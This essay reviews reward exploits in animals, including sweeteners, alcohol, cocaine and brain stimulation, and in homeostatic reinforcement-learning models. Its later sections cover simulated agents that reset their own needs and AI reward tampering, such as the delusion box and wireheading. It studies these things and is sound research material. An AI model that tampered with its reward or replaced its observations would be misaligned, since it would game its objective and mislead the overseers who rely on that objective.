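When Tan and colleagues silenced the pathway from gut to brain, mice no longer developed a preference for sugar over sweetener, but according to *Sweet Taste Is Complex* they were still attracted to sweetness. The pathway therefore seems to protect against sweeteners mainly by adding value to real sugar. This helps an animal that can choose between the two, but an animal with only sweetener may keep drinking it.

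A sweet taste without calories loses some of its value with experience. *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food* reports that animals preferred such a taste and consumed more because of it, but only sugar made them work harder over time. After earlier exposure to saccharin, the dopamine it released fell sharply, while the dopamine released by sugar did not.

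The gut's signal is itself a proxy. Mice also came to prefer MDG, a chemical relative of glucose that they cannot use for energy, over the sweetener. Fructose supplies energy but does not activate the vagal pathway. *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* describes a similar check for fat. Mice that initially preferred a sweetener drank almost nothing but the fat solution within 48 hours. They also switched to fat when the alternative was sugar with the same number of calories, so their preference did not depend on energy alone. A food with the right chemistry but no nutritional value could mislead both the tongue and the gut.

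Experimenters can also imitate the gut's signal inside the brain. In an earlier experiment, cited in the study of hypothalamic neurons, mice preferred sucralose to sugar only when light activated their dopamine neurons as they drank. The light triggered the dopamine release that sugar normally causes through the gut, so the second check did not protect the mice.

It is unclear why the check failed in Valenstein's hungry rats, which had a month to learn which drink contained energy. It may be partly because the sugar solution was too weak to produce a gut signal that could outweigh a much sweeter taste. Tan and colleagues' glucose solution was about 11% sugar, more than three times as strong as Valenstein's. How the signal travels from the gut to the brain is also disputed. Several teams found that rodents still learned to prefer flavours paired with glucose after surgeons had cut the vagus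 nerve below the diaphragm, so there may be a second route, perhaps through the blood. A 2026 review, *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?*, warns that the animal results do not establish that the same mechanisms determine what children choose.

Learning to discount sweetness may protect a rat from saccharin but make it worse at handling sugar. Swithers and Davidson gave some rats food in which sweetness predicted extra calories and others food in which it did not. According to Prepared Foods, a trade magazine, the rats that had eaten yogurt with saccharin later consumed more calories and gained more weight than those that had eaten yogurt with glucose. Swithers and Davidson suggest that once sweetness becomes a poor guide to calories, the body prepares less well for sweet foods that do contain calories.

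The gut's check probably spread because natural foods with similar tastes differ in how well they nourish an animal. It cannot have evolved as a defence against saccharin. An old safeguard can therefore partly protect an animal against a new exploit, so it is too simple to predict strong defences against old exploits and none against new ones.

### Alcohol in wild diets

Yeasts turn some of the sugar in ripe fruit into alcohol. Maro, Sandel and colleagues (2025), in *Ethanol ingestion via frugivory in wild chimpanzees*, measured the alcohol in 20 kinds of fruit that chimpanzees eat at Ngogo in Uganda and Taï in Côte d'Ivoire. They weighted each fruit by the time chimpanzees spend eating it and arrived at averages of 0.32% and 0.31% alcohol by weight. A chimpanzee eats about 4.5 kilograms of fruit a day, so

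4,500 g × 0.0032 ≈ 14 g of alcohol a day.

Allowing for the animals' smaller size, this is like a 70-kilogram person having between 2.2 and 2.6 drinks of 10 grams each.

The estimate is uncertain because Maro and colleagues used different instruments in different field seasons and took the animals' weight and diet from earlier research. They also collected fruit that the chimpanzees had not eaten. If the animals had already eaten the most alcoholic pieces, the true dose is higher than estimated.

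Urine tests in the summer of 2025 confirmed that the alcohol enters the animals' bodies. Exame's *Macacos 'bêbados'?* (2026) reports that 17 of 20 samples from 19 Ugandan chimpanzees contained a breakdown product of alcohol above the test's lower threshold. The researchers checked 11 samples against a higher threshold, and ten exceeded it. A person might reach that level after one or two drinks in the previous day. Spider monkeys in Panama eat fruit with more alcohol, typically 1–2%. Campbell, Maro and colleagues (2022), in *Dietary ethanol ingestion by free-ranging spider monkeys (Ateles geoffroyi)*, found breakdown products of alcohol in five of six urine samples.

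Neither set of tests shows that the animals were seeking alcohol. The alcohol may simply come with the fruit, or its smell may lead them to sugar. The second possibility is part of the "drunken monkey" hypothesis, which traces people's taste for alcohol to fruit-eating ancestors. *The Promise of an Evolutionary Perspective of Alcohol Consumption* lists two other possible benefits: alcohol may stimulate appetite, and it contains calories, about seven per gram. With any of these benefits, attraction to alcohol would help an animal feed. The spider monkeys did not appear to eat more of the fruit with more alcohol, since the share of each fruit they ate was unrelated to the alcohol in what was left. However, captive aye-ayes and slow lorises prefer artificial nectar with more alcohol, up to 4 or 5%.

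Reports of drunkenness are more common where the drink is unusual for the animal. As a rule of thumb, animals that regularly eat fermented food break alcohol down faster and suffer less from it (Pilcher, 2026, *The animals that get the most drunk*). *Tools to tipple* describes chimpanzees at Bossou, Guinea, that use leaves to soak up fermented palm sap from containers people have fixed to the trees.

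| Animal | Source of alcohol | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees at Ngogo and Taï | Ripe fruit, about 0.3% alcohol | No visible drunkenness |
| Chimpanzees at Bossou | Palm sap that people had tapped | Some showed signs of drunkenness |
| Pen-tailed treeshrew | Palm nectar, 0.6% on average and up to 3.8% | No visible drunkenness |
| Bats of Central and South America | Fermented fruit and nectar | Fly as well as when sober |
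| Cedar waxwings | Overripe berries of the Brazilian pepper tree | Often come to harm |

The selection argument predicts this pattern. The treeshrew has evolved to live on its nectar, whereas people brought the pepper tree to North America from South America, so waxwings there have had little time to adapt. But the animals differ in many other ways. None of these reports includes counts of offspring, so they cannot show that drinking reduced any animal's fitness.

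The apparent safeguards also have little to do with reward. SciTechDaily's *Study Reveals That Wild Chimps Consume a Surprising Amount of Alcohol* explains that a chimpanzee would have to eat until its stomach was distended before it got drunk on fruit. That limit doesn't apply to palm sap. The other safeguard is an enzyme that breaks down alcohol in the stomach. Humans, chimpanzees and gorillas share a mutation, presumably inherited from a common ancestor, that made the enzyme 40 times as efficient. If selection favoured the mutation because alcohol was harming fruit-eaters, it made consuming alcohol less harmful without making it less attractive.

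### Unlimited heroin and cocaine

In 1985 Bozarth and Wise, at Concordia University, put tubes into the neck veins of 23 rats and let them give themselves either heroin or cocaine for a month. NZPA-Reuter's *Cocaine believed more lethal than heroin* reports that 90% of the cocaine group died, compared with 36% of the heroin group. The rats on cocaine tended to stop grooming and lost up to 47% of their weight, while those on heroin kept grooming and maintained their weight.

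The cocaine group resembles the popular story of rats that starve themselves for brain stimulation, but cocaine also suppresses appetite and is poisonous. In a later experiment, rats that received cocaine at times they did not control were more likely to die than littermates that took the same amount by pressing a lever. Cocaine can therefore kill a rat that never chose it over food, so the death rate is a poor measure of how rewarding the drug is. The heroin group shows that a rat can take a rewarding drug for weeks and still eat.

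### Sweet water or cocaine

Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007), in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, gave rats an alternative to the drug, which Bozarth and Wise's rats did not have. The rats had free access to food and water in their home cages. Eight times a day, they chose between an intravenous injection of cocaine and 20 seconds of access to saccharin solution, and could have only one. Before choosing, they tried each lever twice, and trials began ten minutes apart. Overall, 94% of the rats preferred saccharin.

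Lenoir and colleagues then looked for conditions that would reverse the choice:

- **Dose:** They increased the cocaine sixfold, to half the dose that causes convulsions, and the rats still preferred saccharin.
- **Delay:** Cocaine took about six seconds to act. Delaying the saccharin by up to 18 seconds reduced the preference only slightly.
- **Price:** Raising the price of both rewards from two presses to eight strengthened the preference for saccharin.
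- **Experience:** Eleven rats first had cocaine for six hours a day, until their daily intake had risen from about 7 to 26 milligrams. They too soon preferred saccharin.

Thirst does not explain the result, because rats chose cocaine over plain water. The absence of calories does not explain it either, because ordinary sugar was just as attractive as saccharin. Other laboratories found that cocaine raises dopamine in the ventral striatum far more than sweet drinks do. The amount of dopamine released there is therefore a poor predictor of what a rat will choose.

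Most of these rats turned down one useless reward for another, so they were not showing a general resistance to false rewards. Lenoir and colleagues suggest that intense sweetness is a supernormal stimulus, one that affects behaviour more strongly than anything natural, because mammals' sweet receptors evolved where sugar was scarce. The experiment kept the rats from taking cocaine in quick succession. The effects of the basic dose lasted about four minutes, so they had mostly worn off before the next choice. To check whether this mattered, the researchers let ten other rats take cocaine freely for an hour just before choosing. These rats also switched to saccharin.

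The finding does not extend to every drug or species. In earlier experiments, monkeys chose high doses of cocaine over dry food even as they lost a great deal of weight, though their food was seldom very sweet and sometimes took ten times as much work to get. Heroin also competes better with saccharin than cocaine does. In *Extended heroin access increases heroin choices over a potent nondrug alternative* (2013), rats chose heroin more often after long access to it. Heroin may therefore be harder than cocaine to give up for something sweet, even though it killed fewer of Bozarth and Wise's rats.

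### New drugs or old poisons

Nesse and Berridge (1997), in *Psychoactive drug use in evolutionary perspective*, argue that pure drugs and direct ways of taking them, such as injection, are evolutionarily new. Such drugs bypass the systems that evolved to process information about the world and act on old brain mechanisms that control emotion and behaviour. On this view, injecting cocaine is much like stimulating the brain with an electrode. A drug that produces a positive emotion gives "a false signal of a fitness benefit", and people can keep wanting the drug after the pleasure has gone.

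In *Psychotropic substance-seeking*, Sullivan and Hagen (2002) reply that people and their ancestors have lived with mind-altering plants for millions of years. Plants make nicotine and cocaine, probably to poison the animals that eat them. Mammals have enzymes that break down such poisons, which Sullivan and Hagen take as evidence of a long shared history. Roanoke College's *Has the Brain Adapted to Drugs?* describes a related idea, the neurotoxin regulation hypothesis, that people evolved to limit their intake of these substances while getting some benefit from them. It cites rats that limited their cocaine intake when they had only short daily access, though rats with longer access took more.

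Lenoir and colleagues' rats regulated their intake too. When cocaine was freely available, they waited an average of 4.3 minutes after a dose of 0.25 milligrams and 17.4 minutes after a dose of 1.5 milligrams. They waited about four times as long after a dose six times as large, so their intake per minute rose by only about half. This regulation need not be an adaptation to plant poisons, since a rat might wait until the last dose wears off, or stop because more would be unpleasant. Selection by coca itself cannot explain the behaviour, because coca grows in South America and the laboratory rat's ancestors lived in Asia.

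The toxin account also has to explain why a poison would be rewarding at all. If the poison only did harm, selection should have made animals dislike it, so either it must also have had a benefit, such as relief from pain, or the reward must be an accident of chemistry. Nesse and Berridge's account explains this more easily, but it does not by itself explain why so many rats give up cocaine for something sweet.

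Both views can be partly right. *Classical and novel psychoactive substances* (2013) accepts that poisonous plant chemicals may sometimes have benefited those who ate them, but argues that fermentation, distillation and purification have outpaced any defences. An animal chewing a leaf gets the drug slowly, in a weak dose and with a bitter taste. A tube into a vein removes all three protections. Researchers could locate the defences by comparing a species that has long eaten a drug-bearing plant with a close relative that has not, giving both the drug first in the leaf and then by injection. If the first species limited its intake better than its relative only when eating the leaf, its defences would lie in taste and digestion. If it also did so with injections, selection would probably have changed how its brain responds to the drug.

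### Exploits that selection has already closed

Suppose a berry once gave birds a strong reward but made most of those that ate it infertile. Birds that disliked the berry would have left more descendants, and after enough generations the whole population would ignore it. Someone watching these birds today couldn't tell whether the berry had ever tempted them. The exploits that field researchers can still observe are therefore mostly new, rare or fairly harmless. If researchers find few damaging ones, selection may have removed the others, or there may never have been many.

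Genes preserve some evidence of the past, but it is often ambiguous. The efficient stomach enzyme would be a safeguard against an exploit only if it spread because it protected apes from alcohol's harm. It might instead have spread because it let them eat overripe fruit that other animals had to leave.

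## Reward defined as relief of bodily need: the mathematics and tests in simulated agents

Field researchers can rarely tell how an animal's brain calculates reward, so they cannot say for certain which exploits are possible. In a mathematical model, researchers choose the rule for reward and can work out how much reward each exploit would give. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) proposed a rule that is a strict form of anchoring. Under this rule, an animal gets reward when something brings its body closer to its set points, and punishment when something takes it further away.

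### From drive to reward

If *x* is the present level of a regulated variable and *s* is its set point, the drive *D* in this model satisfies

*D*ᵐ = |*s*₁ − *x*₁|ⁿ + |*s*₂ − *x*₂|ⁿ + …

with one term for each variable. The exponents *m* and *n* determine how steeply drive grows as the body moves away from its set points. Homeostatic reward is the reduction in drive:

reward = drive before − drive after.

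Suppose that energy is the only variable, its set point is 100, *m* is 1 and *n* is 2. Then

*D* = (100 − level)².

A hungry rat at level 80 has a drive of 20², or 400. It eats three meals of 10 units each:

| Meal | Level | Drive | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 to 90 | 400 to 100 | 300 |
| Second | 90 to 100 | 100 to 0 | 100 |
| Third | 100 to 110 | 0 to 100 | −100 |

Each meal of the same food is less rewarding than the last. The third is punishing because it takes the rat past its set point, so a rat that has learned this will stop after two.

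The formula also makes a hungry rat avoid risk. At level 80, a guaranteed meal of 10 units is worth 300. An even chance of 20 units or nothing provides the same food on average but is worth only 200, because the second 10 units add just 100.

Real needs also compete, as when hunger reduces interest in sex. The squared formula cannot reproduce this because it treats each need separately. Keramati and Gutkin solve this by making *m* greater than 1 and *n* greater than *m*. With *m* = 2 and *n* = 4, a rat two units short of food gets a reward of 3 for eating one unit. If it is also two units short of water, the same food gives a reward of only about 1.5.

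Animals can act before a need arises, which older versions of drive-reduction theory struggled to explain. In one experiment, animals received ethanol every day after a distinctive cue. The ethanol lowered their body temperature at first, but the drop disappeared over eight days. When the cue came without ethanol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Simulated animals with homeostatic reward learned to do the same, because warming up early kept them closer to their set point later.

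Other researchers have since applied the rule to particular needs. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies it to the appetite for salt, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies it to feeding over long periods.

### A ceiling on total reward

The three meals brought a total reward of 300, which is also the rat's drive before the first meal minus its drive after the last. This is no coincidence. The drive after one meal is the drive before the next, so each value in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

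(400 − 100) + (100 − 0) + (0 − 100) = 400 − 100.

Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Over any number of steps *T*,

total reward = *D*₀ − *D*ₜ,

where *D*₀ is the starting drive and *D*ₜ the final drive. Drive cannot fall below zero, so the total can never exceed *D*₀. The hungry rat in the example can get at most 400, however it behaves.

Animals usually value a later reward less than an earlier one. Models represent this with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the reward once for each step of delay. If γ is 0.9, the three meals are worth 300 + 0.9 × 100 − 0.81 × 100 = 309. In general, after *T* steps,

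discounted reward = *D*₀ − (1 − γ)(*D*₁ + γ*D*₂ + … + γᵀ⁻²*D*ₜ₋₁) − γᵀ⁻¹*D*ₜ.

This follows from writing out the rewards and collecting the terms for each drive. *D*₁ appears as −*D*₁ in the first reward and +γ*D*₁ in the discounted second reward, which leaves −(1 − γ)*D*₁. Every later drive except the last leaves a similar remainder. None of the subtracted terms can be negative, so the total still cannot exceed *D*₀.

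If the animal ends at its set point, *D*ₜ is zero and the last term of the formula disappears. Its discounted reward is then the fixed number *D*₀ minus a multiple of its discounted deviations from the set point. The animal therefore gets the most reward by keeping those deviations as small as possible, which is Keramati and Gutkin's main result.

The rat could get from 80 to 100 in two steps by eating two meals of 10 units, or by letting its level fall to 60 and then eating 40 units at once. Without discounting, each route brings a total reward of 400, even though the second could be dangerous. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the direct route brings 390 and the detour only 240.

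Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals need to discount future rewards to keep their bodies stable. This follows from how they define reward, as a change in drive. If an animal were instead penalized at every moment in proportion to its drive, it would have reason to avoid the detour without any discounting.

Keeping the body stable can also conflict with reproductive success. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that a parent may harm its own body to save its young. They add that their theory covers only rewards tied to a variable the body regulates, which leaves out company and novelty.

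### Why rising need must count as a loss

The ceiling depends on treating a rise in need as negative reward. If a rat's brain rewarded relief but did not penalize rising hunger, the rat would have a reason to make itself hungry. It could let its level fall from the set point to 80, collect a reward of 400 by eating its way back, and repeat this for the rest of its life.

Under homeostatic reward, the fall gives a reward of −400 and the recovery gives +400, so the whole cycle sums to zero. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, falling in one step and recovering in the next is worth −400 + 360 = −40, so the rat does better by staying where it is.

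This may be hard for a real brain, because hunger builds up over hours while a meal relieves it in minutes. If the brain registered only half of the rise in hunger, a daily cycle between 100 and 80 would bring a net reward of 200 every day. That would remove the ceiling, but a meal would still reward a hungry rat more than a full one. Evidence that hunger makes food more rewarding is therefore not evidence that a brain has this ceiling.

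Keramati and Gutkin predict that a slightly hungry animal will value a moderate meal more than one so large that it overshoots the set point. Models that multiply the size of the meal by the animal's hunger predict that the larger meal is always worth more. This difference could help to test whether animals count increases in drive as losses.

### Three exploits

A well-fed rat at its set points has no drive to reduce, so homeostatic reward alone gives it no reason to press a lever for current. To explain self-stimulation, the model needs an extra source of reward. The table compares such a source with two exploits that work through drive, leaving out discounting:

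| Exploit | Effect on drive | Ceiling on total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a rewarded act | Drive falls, but must rise again before the act can bring more reward | *D*₀ |
| Resetting the reading of need | The reading falls to zero, then builds up again | *D*₀ |
| Adding *b* directly to reward on each of *N* presses | None | *D*₀ + *bN* |

An animal that keeps repeating a rewarded act soon has no need left to relieve. Going hungry again restores the need, but the animal loses as much reward by getting hungry as it gains from the next meal.

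An animal might instead reset its brain's reading of need. The rat at level 80 would gain a reward of 400 from the first reset and nothing from a second one straight afterwards, and any later rise in the reading would reduce its total reward. This limit on reward does not limit the harm, because the rat's body is still short of energy while its reading of need no longer gives it a reason to eat.

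The last exploit can exceed the ceiling because *b* does not come from a fall in drive, so no later rise in drive cancels it. If *b* is 50, then 100 presses add 5,000 to a total that could not otherwise exceed 400. Discounting limits the added reward to at most *b* ÷ (1 − γ), which is also 5,000 when γ is 0.99, but this limit does not depend on the body's needs. The electrode works this way if its current enters after the brain has taken need into account, as Conover and Shizgal's experiments suggest.

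Hunger could still bring the rat back to food. In the squared model, a 10-unit meal is worth 20*d* − 100 to a rat that is *d* units short, so food becomes more valuable as the rat starves, while *b* stays the same. If *b* were 500, a meal would be worth more than a single press once the rat was more than 30 units short. But a rat can press many times in the time it takes to eat a meal. If it can press 100 times, a *b* of 5 would make those presses worth as much as the meal to a rat 30 units short.

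Rossi and Stutz's eight self-depriving rats did not return to food over four days. Rapid pressing may have given the current too large an advantage, or hunger may have increased *b* as well, as some experiments on food restriction suggest. The squared formula may also overestimate how fast the value of food grows in a very hungry animal. A rat's choices alone would not show which of these explanations are correct, so an experimenter would have to limit the rate of pressing and measure the value of the current and the food separately as the rat grew hungrier.

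### Tasty food and false estimates

Keramati and Gutkin use a similar extra term to explain overeating. They add a fixed amount *T* to the reward for very tasty food, regardless of the animal's needs. In their simulations, hungry animals with access to such food settled above their set point, whereas animals with ordinary food of the same nutritional value settled at it.

The amount of overeating depends on how much nutrition comes with the taste. If each portion contains *K* units of energy, the animal behaves as though its set point were higher by

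*T* ÷ (2*K*).

With *T* = 100 and *K* = 10, the apparent set point rises from 100 to 105. With *K* = 1, it rises to 150. The taste of food can be exploited only up to a point, because each portion moves the body further past its real set point and this eventually outweighs the taste. Electrical current provides no energy, so *K* is zero and nothing outweighs the extra reward.

The model has another weakness even without an extra term. Keramati and Gutkin assume that the brain uses taste to estimate how much a mouthful will reduce drive. An experiment supports this assumption. Thirsty animals learned to press a key for water, and then the experimenter disabled that key and offered a new one. Animals that got water in their mouths from the new key soon switched to it, then pressed it less as their thirst faded, while those that got the same water directly into their stomachs showed no interest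 in it.

The telescoping sum fails when the brain's estimate is wrong. Suppose that saccharin tastes like 10 units of energy. To the rat at level 80, a sip seems to bring a reward of 300. Its level stays at 80, so every later sip seems to bring 300 too, and ten sips bring 3,000. The values in between don't cancel because each sip starts from a different drive than the brain expected after the previous one. Hunger makes each sip seem more rewarding, which fits the finding that hungry rats preferred saccharin to a weak sugar solution.

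Keramati and Gutkin accept that their stability result holds only if the estimates are right on average, and that animals may learn them. As a rat learned that saccharin brings no energy, its estimate would approach zero and saccharin would stop being rewarding. The experiments on sugar in the gut show one way animals correct such estimates. They also show that animals get information from the gut as well as the mouth, so the model is too simple in relying on taste.

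### Cocaine and a moving set point

Keramati, Durand and colleagues (2017), in *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder*, extended the model to cocaine. They assume that the drug raises some internal variable, probably related to the effect of dopamine on neurons in the nucleus accumbens. A dose is rewarding when it brings this variable closer to its set point. Each dose also slightly raises the set point, which slowly falls back when the animal goes without the drug.

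This could explain why rats with longer access take more cocaine. In earlier experiments, rats with one hour of access a day took a steady amount, while rats with six hours gradually took more, eventually about three times as much as the first group. In the model, the set point recovers from a one-hour session during the 23 hours without cocaine, but 18 hours are too short for it to recover from a six-hour session, so it climbs from day to day. In the simulations, the daily rise and recovery balanced at about three hours of access.

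Keramati and colleagues predicted that a rat with a high set point would start working for cocaine at a lower dose than other rats and would also reach a higher maximum rate of injections. They found this relation in existing data from 17 rats.

The other prediction concerned what rats do when the dose suddenly shrinks. In older models, a rat takes another dose as soon as its level drops below the set point, so after the change it should simply take doses more often. Keramati and colleagues predicted that the rat would wait until its level had fallen far enough for a full dose to be worth taking. The first small dose would then leave it well short of the set point, so it would take several more in quick succession. They gave 21 rats injections of 1 milligram for an hour, then 0.125 milligrams for another hour. As predicted, the first two intervals between doses after the change were significantly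 shorter than those later in the hour.

This is good evidence that rats keep cocaine's effect near some level, but it does not show that the level moves. The main evidence for a moving set point is that assuming one reproduces the increase in cocaine use, but other slow changes in the brain might also explain that increase.

In this model, cocaine resembles the second exploit more than the third. It raises the regulated variable, so another dose brings no reward once the variable has reached its set point. But each dose helps create the need that later doses relieve. An animal that counted this later need against the dose that caused it would find cocaine much less attractive.

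*Addiction as a computational process gone awry* (2004) proposes a model closer to electrode stimulation, based on the theory that dopamine signals the difference between the reward an animal expected and what it got. Normally, the animal learns to expect the reward and the difference shrinks to zero. In the model, an addictive drug adds dopamine that learning cannot cancel. Each dose therefore seems better than expected, however many came before, and the animal chooses the drug too often.

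Cocaine and electrical stimulation may need different models. Rats space out their doses of cocaine, but some of Olds's rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed the lever for as long as they physically could. His rat with a septal electrode slowed down when the current was available all day, so a single extra term does not describe every electrode site.

### When a learner misses the best behaviour

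The ceiling describes how much reward an agent could collect, but agents also have to learn which behaviour collects it. This mattered in Metoyer's simulations, where agents had needs to see new views, pick up objects and open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew with time, and drive was the sum of the squared needs. Relieving the needs could therefore earn at most 0.75 in reward, while reaching the goal quickly earned almost 1.

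An agent therefore had no reason to give up the goal. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each of two tasks and found that the best tested routes, with one or two uses of the action that reset all needs to zero, earned a discounted total reward of at least 1.46. An agent that never reached the goal could get at most 0.75.

Even so, only 2 of the 80 agents with the reset action learned the first task. In a second task, where agents had to unlock a door and pick up a ball, they solved 0 of 20 runs with the reset and 20 of 20 without it. In one comparison on the first task, agents rewarded only for reaching the goal solved 11 of 20 runs, while agents that also had needs they could reset themselves solved one.

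In the first task, these agents' movements stayed close to random. They found the key in 73–92% of episodes but opened the door in only 14–17%. A completely random agent would use the reset on about 14% of its steps, but in one version of the experiment the trained agents used it on only 6%. It would therefore be misleading to say that they had simply learned to press the reset.

Metoyer suggests an untested explanation. An agent that acts at random will press the reset often enough to keep its needs low, so it can collect most of the 0.75 without learning anything about the task. The trained agents collected 93–96% of this amount, after discounting. The agent can still learn from its needs, but mostly about when to press. It seldom reaches the goal by chance, and the frequent small rewards from pressing may obscure that rare large one.

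The training records fit this explanation. All but one of the 80 agents with the reset reached the goal, typically for the first time about 27,000 steps into the 2 million steps of training. But of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only seven showed signs of having partly learned the task. Most never learned a good strategy, rather than learning one and then abandoning it.

A small cost for each reset changed the result:

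| Cost of each reset | Runs solved | Median share of steps spent on the reset |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

A rough calculation suggests why a cost of 0.1 was enough. Each need grew by 1/160 a step in this test, so *n* steps after a reset, if nothing else had relieved the needs, another reset would bring

3 × (*n* ÷ 160)².

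This exceeds 0.01 after 10 steps, but exceeds 0.1 only after 30. The shortest solutions took a median of 17 steps. With the higher penalty, frequent resets lost reward, and an agent that went straight to the goal would usually finish before a second reset was worth making.

The agents also repeated rewarded acts even when this lost them reward overall. Without a reset action, some kept dropping the key and picking it up again. They did this in 9 of 20 runs when needs grew by 1/40 a step, and in 18 of 20 when needs grew by 1/30. They lost reward because picking up the key relieved one need while the other two stayed high. For comparison, Metoyer gave other agents a fixed bonus for each pick-up or door change, with no ceiling. These agents exploited the bonus in all 20 runs, picking up the key about 297 times an episode and collecting a bonus of about 77. The fixed bonus plays the same role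 as *b*, and these agents gained reward overall by exploiting it.

### Failed predictions and the comparison with animals

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each main round of experiments, and 9 of the 23 failed. One failed prediction was that a penalty of 0.1 would leave most agents still using the reset and failing the task. Another was that agents would also keep repeating rewarded acts in the second task, but none of the 80 runs without the reset ended that way. A formula meant to predict when agents would repeat rewarded acts also failed. These failures make it risky to predict how other learners would behave.

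Both tasks took place on small grids, and every agent used the same learning method with nearly the same settings. One untested setting controls how strongly the method encourages varied behaviour, which matters because the failing agents acted almost at random. Metoyer checked the best routes only after the experiments, and calculated them for an agent that could see the whole grid, although the agents tested saw only the part in front of them.

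Unlike these agents, a young rat does not start by moving at random, because it inherits behaviour that helps it to feed. It also meets food far more often than the agents met their goal, so frequent relief is less likely to interfere with what it needs to learn. Rats did show an effect similar to that of the small penalty. When experimenters made them work harder for each reward, they gave up much more of their electrical stimulation than of their food.

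### Changing the reward or changing what it reads

Engineers who design artificial agents face a similar problem, and some of their distinctions help sort the animal cases. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, separate two kinds of reward tampering. An agent can alter the reward function, which turns information about the world into reward, or it can alter the information the function receives.

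Metoyer's reset belongs to the second kind, because it changes the needs that the reward function takes as input but not the function itself. A drug that made a starving animal's brain register a full stomach would also belong there. Everitt and colleagues put Olds and Milner's rats in the first kind, because they count interfering with the function's output as tampering with the function, and the electrical current seems to interfere with that output. However, their description of rats that forgot to eat and sleep is too broad, since rats did so only under certain conditions.

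As long as the reward function subtracts the later drive from the earlier one, false readings of drive cannot push the total reward above *D*₀. This limit no longer applies if the agent can change the function itself to add to the result.

False information is much more dangerous when reward has no such ceiling. Ring and Orseau (2011) imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its own observations. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) summarises their argument that an agent that receives reward as part of its observations will use the box, because the box can give it the maximum reward of 1 at every step and it expects a lower average otherwise. Ring and Orseau argue that an agent seeking a fixed goal would also use the box, as would an agent that wants to predict its observations. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that the predicting agent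 would do so because the box's output is easier to predict than the world. An agent seeking knowledge would not use the box consistently. Hibbard notes that these arguments are not complete proofs.

In a small simulation in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an agent could choose among 20 states. In some it received its true reward, and in others a delusion reversed the reward or fixed it at −3 or 3. As the argument predicts, an agent that maximised reward always chose a state that fixed it at 3. Another agent maximised an estimate of what the reward stood for, and could choose only from a restricted set of actions, which under most settings led only to states without delusions. But this agent needed to know two such states in advance, a demanding requirement for an animal.

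An agent rewarded for survival may still be able to exploit its reward. *On Reward Function for Survival* (2016) shows that a suitable reward function can turn survival into an ordinary reward-learning problem. If the agent receives this reward through observations that it can replace, Ring and Orseau's argument still applies, and the agent could make itself observe that it was safe while it starved.

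An exploiter that plans ahead would still have a reason to eat, because it can collect no reward once it is dead. Suppose that an agent gets the same reward for every step at its lever and will die unless it leaves now for a meal lasting *k* steps. If it stays, it collects *k* more rewards and dies. If it eats, it misses those rewards but collects all the later ones. Leaving aside later meals, it does better to eat when

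γᵏ > ½.

With γ at 0.99, the agent should leave for a meal that takes up to 68 steps. A less patient agent, with γ at 0.9, should leave only if the meal takes six steps or fewer. An animal can therefore exploit its reward system and still look after itself, if it foresees the danger and cares enough about later rewards. Valenstein and Beer's rat survived 20 days of self-stimulation, though ordinary thirst and hunger could explain this without foresight.

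Designers can also change how an agent judges its plans. Everitt and colleagues discuss agents that evaluate the future with their present reward function. Such an agent gains nothing by planning to alter the function, because it evaluates the result with the present one. Hibbard proposes agents that value states of the world, as represented in their own models, instead of the observations they expect. If such an agent valued being well fed, it would see that the delusion box left it hungry.

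Both solutions require an agent to predict the consequences of an action before taking it. They would not protect an animal that just repeats whatever last raised its reward signal, as a rat at a lever can do.
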